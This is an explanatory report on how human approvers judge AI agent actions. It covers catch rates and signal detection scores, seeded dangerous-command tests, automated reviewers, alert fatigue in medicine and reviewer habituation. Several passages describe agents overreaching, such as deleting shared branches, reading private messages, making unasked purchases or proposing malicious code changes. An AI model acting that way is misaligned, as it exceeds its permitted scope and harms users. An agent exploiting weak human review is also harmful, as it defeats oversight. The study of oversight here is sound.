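# How an approver's device, location, workload and hour affect decisions on AI agent actions

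## What an approval step does and how to score a decision

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step work by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Many agents hold some of these actions at an approval step until a person, the approver, allows or refuses them. Approvers may answer at a desk, on a phone on a train, in the middle of other work, against a deadline, or just after an alert has woken them. The setting of a decision includes these conditions and the number of requests the approver has already answered.

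Hardly anyone has varied the approver's setting in an experiment on agent approvals, so it is still mostly unknown whether a bad setting leads to bad approvals. Researchers have varied the setting for related tasks, such as answering clinical alerts, heeding security warnings, handling incidents and working just after waking. To use their results, a designer needs to know where in the approval process the setting has an effect, and needs a score that distinguishes careful approvers from those who click through without checking.

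### The path of one request

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work in a code repository. The agent lists the branches on the remote server, picks out those that match a pattern, and proposes a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

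Software sorts the proposal before any person sees it. In the scheme Anthropic documents for developers building on its Claude models, fixed rules can allow or deny the command outright. If no rule settles it, the agent pauses until the developer's application returns an answer. An automated reviewer, a separate model that checks the action, can also decide in the person's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced such a reviewer as the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In those sessions, manual approval returns only after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total.

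An approver can approve a command and have the system remember the choice, so that matching commands skip the prompt in future. An approver who is tired on Monday can therefore remove a request that they would have read carefully on Tuesday.

If the deletion does need a person's approval, a notification goes out. It may be a line in the terminal where the approver is already working, or a message by Slack, email or push. Anthropic offers push notifications to a phone when Claude needs a decision, and OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026) describes users who approve an agent's next step while waiting for coffee or choose between two approaches during a commute. The approver's device, location and workload become factors at this step, and so does the hour, since a push notification can arrive at any time of day or night.

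The approver then reads the prompt. To judge the branch deletion, they have to find out whether the branches are local or shared, whether a colleague still needs them, and whether anyone could restore them. At a desk they can check in a second window. On a phone they depend more on what the app displays, which in OpenAI's case includes terminal output, test results and code changes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely from whether the person can notice them and tell them apart. A small screen or a place without access to the repository mostly limits access to the cues, while sleepiness, a second task and a long run of earlier prompts mostly make them harder to notice.

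*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates the last of these with two reviewers, one who gets five requests a day and one who gets five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless approval, the second reviewer is primed to keep clicking and lets a later malicious action through. This is a premise of a modelling exercise, not a measurement of people, but it shows why the number of earlier requests is as much a part of the setting as the device.

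The approver can now allow the command, edit it first (for example, so that it touches only local branches), or refuse and give a reason, which the agent can use to find another way. How long they have to answer is a design choice. Anthropic lets a request stay pending indefinitely. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the software records the held action, returns a state that the developer can store, and resumes the same run from that state once the approver has decided, even if that is much later. Nothing technical forces a quick reply, so the hurry usually comes from an incident in progress, a waiting customer or an idle agent. If there is a time limit, somebody has to decide what happens when nobody answers in time. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed", meaning that the action does not run if the review times out.

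Finally, the branches are either deleted or kept. If a colleague needed a deleted branch, the approver may not find out until days later, or ever, and this delay matters for the evidence discussed below.

### Two rates and the trouble with approval rate

Every request is either harmful or acceptable, and the approver either refuses it or allows it. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the approver refuses. The false refusal rate is the share of acceptable requests that the approver refuses. Anthropic scores its automated reviewer by its false-negative rate, which is one minus the catch rate, and its false-positive rate, which is the same as the false refusal rate.

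Most logs record neither, because nobody has labelled the requests. They do record the approval rate, but approvers with the same rate can differ greatly in how well they decide. Suppose two approvers each answer the same 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful.

| | Approver A | Approver B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (of 10) | 7 | 1 |
| Acceptable requests refused (of 990) | 20 | 26 |
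| Approval rate | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Catch rate | 70% | 10% |
| False refusal rate | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| d′ | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| c | 0.8 | 1.6 |

A and B each refused 27 requests, so their approval rates are the same, but A stopped seven harmful actions and B stopped one. The percentage of correct decisions barely helps either. A scores 97.7% and B scores 96.5%, while somebody who approves everything unread scores 99%. Anthropic reports an approval rate of about 97% for permission prompts in Claude Code, which could result from good review or from no review.

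The last two rows of the table come from signal detection theory, a method that psychologists developed for decisions on uncertain evidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies it to job tests in which people check an AI's work. In the theory, each request gives the approver a weaker or stronger impression of danger. Harmful requests seem more dangerous on average, but some look routine, and some harmless requests look alarming. The approver refuses a request when the impression of danger is stronger than a cutoff.

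The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, counted in standard deviations. It expresses how well the approver tells harmful from acceptable, and a value of zero means not at all:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2%) is about −2. The difference between the two z values is 0.52 − (−2.05) = 2.57 for A and −1.28 − (−1.94) = 0.66 for B.

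The criterion c gives the place of the cutoff, and so the approver's general readiness to refuse:

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false refusal rate)]

With refusal as the positive response, zero means no leaning either way, a positive value means a leaning towards approval, and a lower value means more readiness to refuse. (B has the higher c despite refusing as often as A because c counts from the midpoint between the two averages, and for B the averages lie close together.)

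Catching one more harmful request would have raised B's d′ from 0.7 to 1.1. A person who refused 27 of the 1,000 requests at random would catch at least one harmful one about a quarter of the time, so B's record is hardly evidence of skill. A catch rate of exactly 0 or 100% gives no finite d′, so researchers replace it with the rate for half a case caught or half a case missed. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, add that d′ is independent of the cutoff only if both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width. Researchers can test that assumption with graded ratings but not with allow-or-refuse answers. It may well fail for agent requests, because "harmful" covers both an obvious disk wipe and a subtle leak of a password. d′ is still much better than the approval rate for comparing the same approvers on the same mix of requests.

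### How a setting moves either measure

Suppose approver A catches 7 of 10 harmful requests in the morning and 4 of 10 in the evening. The number of false refusals helps identify the cause. If A still distinguishes harmful from acceptable requests equally well but is readier to approve, false refusals also fall, from 20 to about 2. If A's cutoff is unchanged but A distinguishes them less well, with d′ down to about 1.0, false refusals rise to about 100.

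A lower d′ and a shifted cutoff need different remedies. A screen that cuts off the end of a long command removes evidence and lowers d′, and urging the approver to take more care won't bring the missing text back. An approver who wants to get back to a meeting may have seen the evidence clearly but set a higher bar for refusing. The entry on the subject in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists instructions, incentives and the speed-accuracy trade-off among the things that move the cutoff, and *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the payoffs of right and wrong answers a similar role. A setting can cause both problems at once, and time pressure is a likely example because it shortens the reading and makes approval the convenient answer.

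The catch rate alone cannot show whether an approver's cutoff has moved or their discrimination has worsened. Factory inspectors, for example, often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a moved cutoff, and that this finding has led to remedies that would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) criticize laboratory research on sustained attention for persistently treating a falling detection rate as a loss of discrimination. They also point out that when false alarms are already close to zero, they can hardly fall further, so a moved cutoff cannot be distinguished from poorer discrimination. The same problem affects agent approvals when approvers refuse only 2% of acceptable requests.

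Making approvers readier to refuse catches more harmful actions but also blocks more acceptable ones, and how many more depends on d′. Approver A's cutoff is the best available if missing a harmful action is about 14 times as bad as refusing an acceptable one. If it is 1,000 times as bad, A should refuse nearly every harmful request and, with the same d′, about 35% of the acceptable ones, which few teams would tolerate for long. Better evidence on the screen, or a second check, can raise the catch rate without so many needless refusals. Anthropic's automated reviewer illustrates the effect of a second check. Its fast first stage caught 93.4% of a set of real overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary traffic. With a slower reasoning stage added, it caught 83% and blocked 0.4%, so d′ rose from about 2.9 to 3.6 while the cutoff moved towards approval. The set held only 52 overreaching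 actions, so the exact values deserve little weight.

### What kind of study, and does it carry over?

The best evidence about a setting comes from a randomised experiment, which assigns people by chance to phone or desk, or to day or night. Any difference in catch rate beyond chance variation then comes from the setting. Another good design has the same person decide in both settings, with different requests and in shuffled order, so that the person's natural carefulness affects both results equally. In either design, the experimenter has to know the right answers. For agent approvals, this usually means a seeded test, which places a harmless imitation of a dangerous request among real ones. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it swapped one prompt in each tester's coding session for a plainly dangerous command, but the study compared people with an automated reviewer on the same commands, not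 phones with desks. A test of settings also has to score decisions on acceptable requests, because an approver who refuses everything gets a perfect score on the planted ones.

Correlations in logs and surveys are easier to collect and much easier to misread. Approvals at 3 a.m. come disproportionately from incidents, which produce harder requests, so a poor record at night may not be caused by the hour. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is also hard to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, manually approved ones contained serious unintended harm more than twice as often as automatically reviewed ones, but users had mostly chosen their mode and may have chosen it to suit the work. In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents more often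 approved actions without close review. Knowing about the problems presumably did not make them careless. Wu and colleagues point out that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more. The association remained after adjusting for frequency and length of use, but they do not interpret it as causal.

Self-reported confidence is also a poor measure of how well people catch defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing agents and found that their confidence stayed flat across tasks while their success at finding defects varied a great deal. If a study finds that people are equally confident on a phone and at a desk, that is very little evidence that they catch defects equally well on both.

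Much of the evidence comes from other fields, so before applying a result to agents, a designer needs to check whether the task studied is similar. An airport screener looks for a shape in an image, while an approver has to work out what a command will do and often has to decide what to check first. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the hidden defect. Results from studies of spotting things may be of little use in understanding that failure.

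A study may measure a different kind of error from approving a harmful action. A sleep study may measure slower reactions, and an interruption study may measure how long people take to resume their work, but a slow, correct refusal only leaves the agent idle for a few minutes. Clinical research often counts overrides, cases in which a clinician proceeds despite a software alert, but an override can be the right decision. A higher override rate in some setting therefore doesn't prove worse judgement, and neither does a higher approval rate.

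Laboratory results may also not apply to real approvals if harmful cases are rarer in practice. In many laboratory tasks, half of all trials contain a target. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, reviewed in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cutting that share from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity shifted the cutoff away from reporting a target by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but had no reliable effect on d′. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true shift may be smaller.

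The shift may not fully carry over to agent approvals, because it was markedly stronger when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right, and approvers seldom learn that. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even became more willing to report a category when it was rare. The direction of the shift for agent approvals therefore has to be measured, and the catch rate in a test where half the requests are harmful is a poor estimate of the catch rate when one in a hundred is.

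## How often people catch harmful agent actions

Three experiments published in 2026 measured how often people catch an agent's harmful or faulty work, and the rates ranged from about 14% to about 60%. The rate was lowest when Anthropic planted a dangerous command in coding sessions. *Looks Fine to Me* tested people on finished code with hidden defects. The rate was highest in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where people supervised a simulated personal assistant that sometimes went beyond its task.

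| Study | People | What they judged | How common harm was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Permission prompts from a coding agent | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | 36 people with basic Python | Finished code from an agent | Hidden defect in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Yan | 34 adults outside the software industry | An assistant's everyday actions | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |

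The tasks differ too much for a ranking, but they give a baseline against which to judge a worse setting.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired its testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

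The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. With a sample of this size, the margin of error is only about two percentage points either way. Auto mode, the company's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
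|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

In this test, people caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer let through (about 5%), compared with about 15% of those it blocked. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the commands that the reviewer missed were probably harder for people to catch too. Blocking every command that either the reviewer or a person refused would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone.

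Testers did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The fall is steep, but the 17% seems more important. Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved a plainly dangerous command. If everybody had done as well as the early group, the overall catch rate would have been 17% instead of 13.6%, so wear within the session accounts for only a small part of the misses. (Some testers may have arrived with a habit of approving, which a single session cannot reveal.)

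The post doesn't report how often testers refused safe prompts, so the fall could reflect a lower d′ or a moved cutoff. Suppose that early in a session they refused 3% of safe prompts, the share of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse. Their d′ would then be about 0.9. If they later refused only 0.5% of safe prompts, a catch rate of 5% would fit the same d′, and only the cutoff would have moved. If they still refused 3%, the same catch rate would mean d′ had dropped to about 0.2, close to guessing.

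### What could be wrong with the 13.6%

The testers probably caught fewer harmful actions because they had no code of their own to lose. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. A tester who approved a destructive command in a throwaway environment may have correctly judged that it could do no harm there. People outside a project also know less about which files matter.

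The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual and raised the catch rate. They are "paid professional testers" in the post's text but "paid developers" in the caption of Anthropic's chart, so it is unclear how much they knew about programming. Anyone who didn't know what the command did had little chance of refusing it for the right reason. My guess is that developers guarding their own work probably catch somewhat more than 13.6%, but how much more is unknown.

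Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default, and it chose the commands and which results to report. That interest is more likely to have inflated the reviewer's 89% than to have lowered the human figure, because blatant commands should be the easiest for a person to spot. The reviewer's score also depends on the test. On synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it missed 12% before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous cases, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The reviewer missed significantly more than Anthropic had reported for real traffic, particularly because it did not monitor file edits. The gap between 13.6% and 89% therefore applies to blatant commands and may be quite different for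 subtle ones.

As far as the post shows, testers were not randomly assigned to see the dangerous command early or late, so the fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between the groups. Testers who approve quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless people, which would make the figures overstate the effect of the earlier prompts. If the least interested testers instead finished early, the figures understate it. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat, which is some evidence that the late commands were no harder to recognise. The post does not give the number of testers in each group.

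Yan's experiment is good evidence that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention. Participants supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and spending. Some of its actions were part of the assigned task, such as booking a ride to the airport, and others were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. The overreach included phoning the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would consider helpful and 30 of the 34 allowed. Excluding that action, they blocked 68% of the overreach.

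Several differences could explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers. The requests described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. There were only 18 requests, and the session took about 11 minutes on average. Overreach was also common, although this may have mattered less than expected. For another 44 people, a model approved eight of the required actions, leaving ten requests, of which seven were overreach. This second group approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the first group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

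### Approvals and harm in real sessions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. But the difference doesn't measure inattention, since users can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, and unwanted plans are surely far more common than harmful commands.

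Many actions never reach a person. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover any Python or Node script, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Because the study covers only reports of trouble, it cannot show how often approvers catch harmful actions.

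Anthropic compared manually approved sessions with automatically reviewed ones, using flagged sessions from May and June 2026 from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for how explicitly the user had asked for the action and for severity on a ten-point scale, where 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically reviewed ones. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level tested.

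The safety systems could produce such a gap just by flagging automatic sessions more readily. For example, if each mode had 10,000 sessions and 20 of them were seriously harmful, the two modes would be equally safe. But if the systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions would be seriously harmful, compared with 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones. If the systems instead flag automatic sessions less readily, the true gap is wider than the published one. Anthropic does not report the flagging rates. Harm in a manually approved session may also not be the approver's mistake, because an existing rule may have allowed the action without a prompt. The comparison is some evidence for automated review, but it is a poor measure of how well people decide.

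### What developers report about their own reviewing

Surveys cannot measure how often people catch harmful actions, but they can show which actions developers say they approve without close review. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked their 203 respondents how often they did this for seven types of action. About 64% said they did so often for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools.

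Developers who carefully review the code their agents write are not clearly more careful about approving agent actions. Among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of this code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The true difference could be substantial in either direction. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) were less likely to approve four of the seven action types without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

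Developers counted toward the 61% if they approved even one type of action without close review, which can be sensible when the action is familiar and low-risk. The sample was also unusual. The researchers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid research platform, and kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspected bots and implausibly fast answers. The survey shows that many developers knowingly skip close review, but it did not measure how much harm results.

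In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, about 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Some of the 18 people interviewed for the same study blamed deadlines. One, with three hours left to deliver, said "I'm not going to read anything", and another said they often approved requests without much thought when in a rush. These accounts are among the most direct evidence on time pressure in agent approvals, but they come from people explaining their own behaviour after the fact.

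Competing work may also affect approvals, though the evidence is weak. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents agreed that they sometimes approved generated code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Agreement was somewhat stronger among those who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks (a correlation of 0.24) or to handle approval requests and other interruptions (0.22). However, the question was about code rather than actions, and approving code they don't understand could be what makes people find later work more demanding.

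### Checking without finding the defect

Human review can catch harmful agent actions. In one case in the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), a reviewer refused an agent's malicious code change. *Looks Fine to Me* shows in more detail how review fails. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and one with a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

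Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. In 34 of the 43 misses with a confidence rating, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

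Laziness explains few of the misses, since participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 cases the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own work. In 40 cases it addressed a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those it produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Five participants produced such evidence but did not recognise what it meant.

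One task asked for a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero, but the participant first had to suspect that refunds might be handled wrongly. An approver faces the same difficulty when a command's danger lies in something the prompt doesn't mention.

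Success rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions performed. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised defects more often. Practice may explain part of the gain. Seeing a visible failure also seemed to make participants more attentive for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The latter result comes from only six people, so it is only a plausible hypothesis that the effect fades.

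Code review allows much more time than people usually spend on a permission prompt. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though the longer time includes the repair. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. Eight seconds is too short in any setting to catch a harmful action that can be recognised only by running a test or looking something up.

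### Which settings the studies varied

None of these experiments compared devices or assigned people to different places, time limits or amounts of competing work. *Looks Fine to Me* used a single desktop interface in a laboratory. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), an experiment on people overseeing a web agent as it encountered manipulative page designs, accepted only participants with access to a desktop. The difference between work and personal projects in Salerno and colleagues' survey concerns what is at stake more than the approver's location.

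The studies did not deliberately vary the hour either. Yan's simulated day had morning, afternoon and evening scenes, but these all took place in one 11-minute session, so the evening scene did not test the effect of a day's fatigue. The number of earlier requests is the only part of the setting with a measured association, which comes from Anthropic's figures for early and late prompts. Wu and colleagues still list its effect on how closely developers review requests as a hypothesis for future studies.

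No published experiment appears to have given people the same agent requests on a phone and at a desk, in different places, or by day and just after waking. But the baseline catch rate limits how much harm a bad setting can do. If approvers at their best catch only 14% of dangerous commands, a bad setting can lower that rate by at most 14 percentage points, and a better setting will still leave most of those commands uncaught. Where people catch 60%, as in Yan's study, a bad setting could lower the rate by much more.

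## Limiting how many requests one person receives

Designers often cannot choose where approvers are or what else they are doing, but they can decide how many requests each approver receives. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which suggests that the number of requests matters. Far more evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have analysed how clinicians responded to millions of warnings from prescribing software.

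### How a drug alert works

Suppose a doctor orders ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic, for a patient who already takes the blood thinner warfarin. The software checks the new drug against each of the patient's other drugs in a database of known interactions. If it finds a pair whose severity rating reaches the hospital's threshold, an alert window opens over the order. The doctor can cancel the order, which counts as accepting the alert, or override the alert and prescribe both drugs. Some hospitals require the doctor to give a reason for an override.

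Overriding a drug alert resembles allowing an agent's action, and cancelling the order resembles refusing one. Both kinds of prompt interrupt other work and can be dismissed with one click. But a drug alert is about the clinician's own order, and the clinician has usually seen the patient and may have good reasons for the drug combination. An approver judges a machine's proposal and may know little about it beyond the prompt. A drug alert also names a specific danger, while a permission prompt may show only a command. Override rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often people wrongly approve agent actions. The effects of alert volume, repetition and grouping are more likely to apply to agent approvals.

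### How often overrides are right

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Pharmacists, doctors and nurses checked the overrides against patient charts and guidelines, and judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate. For drug interaction alerts alone, the range was 0% to 95%. Raters within a study mostly agreed, so much of the spread probably comes from differences in hospitals, alerts and rating criteria.

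A warning labelled very severe can be a false alarm for a particular patient. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022), prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 such warnings. Pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. One combination of two types of blood thinner produced half of the alerts.

Other overrides are mistakes. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary care providers who overrode interaction alerts most often. Reviewers found 68% of the overrides appropriate. Many of the rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

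### Overload or habituation

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians stop responding to alerts. The overload hypothesis is that clinicians lack the time or attention to pick out the alerts that matter, so acceptance should fall as workload, work complexity and the number of uninformative alerts rise. The desensitisation hypothesis, which is close to habituation, is that seeing the same alert repeatedly weakens the response, so acceptance of a new alert should peak early and then decline.

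The data came from 112 primary care clinicians at health centres in and around New York City between January 2010 and June 2013. They covered about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders, which suggest care such as a vaccine or a test. Clinicians typically accepted about 19% of reminders. They accepted under 1% of drug alerts, a rate that could hardly fall further, so the clearest results are for reminders:

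| Difference between clinicians | Difference in reminder acceptance, relative to the starting rate |
|---|---|
| 100 more patient visits a year | About 1% higher, could be chance |
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Repeats make up 5 percentage points more of all reminders | 10% lower |
| One more medical condition per patient, on average | 51% lower, narrowly short of statistical significance |

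A repeat here means the same alert sent to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. For a typical clinician, repeats made up 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts. Clinicians who overrode an alert the first time also overrode 88% of its repeats if it was a reminder and 99.9% if it was a drug alert.

Ancker and colleagues read these results as support for overload, but part of the association may run in the opposite direction. A clinician who ignores a vaccine reminder is likely to see it again at the patient's next visit, while ordering the vaccine resolves it. Clinicians who accept few reminders would therefore get more repeats and more reminders per visit, even if neither affected them. The lack of a workload effect is also hard to interpret, because visits per year measure how much a clinician works, and the data did not cover interruptions, multitasking or time pressure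 when an alert appeared.

The test of desensitisation used only six new reminders. One, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak followed by a fall, but patients may have been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Other evidence supports desensitisation more strongly. In a trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, followed 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital through 2.7 million alerts. The override rate began to rise after about a year and was on average 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The increase was larger among doctors who received more alerts. But the software began issuing alerts more often at around the same time, so the rise may reflect heavier load as well as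 longer exposure.

Interviews help explain how both could happen. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some described alerts they no longer noticed. Others recognised an alert by its title or colour and dismissed it without reading the rest, and this often did not feel like fatigue to them. Alerts that took much effort to interpret did feel tiring, and some doctors eventually dismissed those by reflex too. The doctors rarely blamed volume alone, but they complained about it when alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or when several arrived at once. One who saw up to ten together found it "hard to tell which ones are actually worth stopping for".

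Some doctors in the study became more careful after making a mistake, but the habit of clicking through tended to return. One doubted that a new colour or typeface would help for long, since people stop paying attention to it after seeing it 20 times in a day. This is a reason to remove needless agent approval requests before redesigning the prompt.

### What happens when low-value alerts disappear

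When Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own record system with a commercial one, interrupting drug interaction alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders, and acceptance fell from 31% to 6% (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018, *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*). Extra trivial alerts cannot fully explain the fall, because acceptance also dropped for the same drug pairs. For example, acceptance of the alert for combining the antidepressant citalopram with the stomach drug omeprazole fell from 30% to 9%.

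In March 2016 the hospital hid the least severe alerts, which halved the number of interaction alerts. Acceptance of the most severe ones rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, and acceptance of medium ones from 6.9% to 9.2%. These gains were small, perhaps partly because medication alerts of all kinds fell much less, from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders.

Wright and colleagues think losing the distinction between severity levels probably mattered more than the number of alerts. The old system blocked the most dangerous combinations, required a reason for overriding medium alerts and displayed mild ones without interrupting. When the hospital first introduced those levels years earlier, acceptance of medium alerts rose from 10% to 29%. An approval step that shows a file deletion and a harmless search in the same kind of window loses this advantage.

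A higher acceptance rate can also mislead. Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity in January 2014. Knight, Maygers and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, compared the five months before and after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medication orders with at least one alert | 61,923 | 39,254 |
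| Of these, cancelled by the clinician | 3,249 | 2,884 |
| Share cancelled | 5.3% | 7.4% |

The share rose, but clinicians cancelled 365 fewer orders. The study did not measure how many of those cancellations had been useful, so its results don't show whether patients lost anything.

The rise in acceptance of interaction alerts, from 2.1% to 3.9% among orders with a single alert, doesn't prove that clinicians paid more attention. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate alerts would have produced roughly the same rise without any change in behaviour. Acceptance of other kinds of alert should also have risen if fewer alerts had freed up attention, but it stayed at 7.7% for duplicate-drug alerts and fell from 21% to 18% for allergy alerts. Wright and colleagues compared alerts within the same severity level, so the small gain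 they found is better evidence that a lighter load changes how people respond.

### Do code reviewers become less careful?

The closest long-term evidence on agents comes from Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026). *Habituation at the Gate* examines people's reviews of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) from AI coding agents. A reviewer can approve, ask for changes or only comment, so approval is much less common than it is for permission prompts. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, with 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

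Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten stages. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the rise in approvals was smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

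Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would also produce this pattern. The number of comments is a poor measure of how closely someone read the code, because reviewers often comment on things they want changed. A careful reviewer who finds fewer faults will comment less and approve more.

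The study also found that approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 38% in January to 29% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. Better agent code remains a possible explanation, since the agents received updates during the period. The size of the pull requests barely changed, but large pull requests can improve in quality too.

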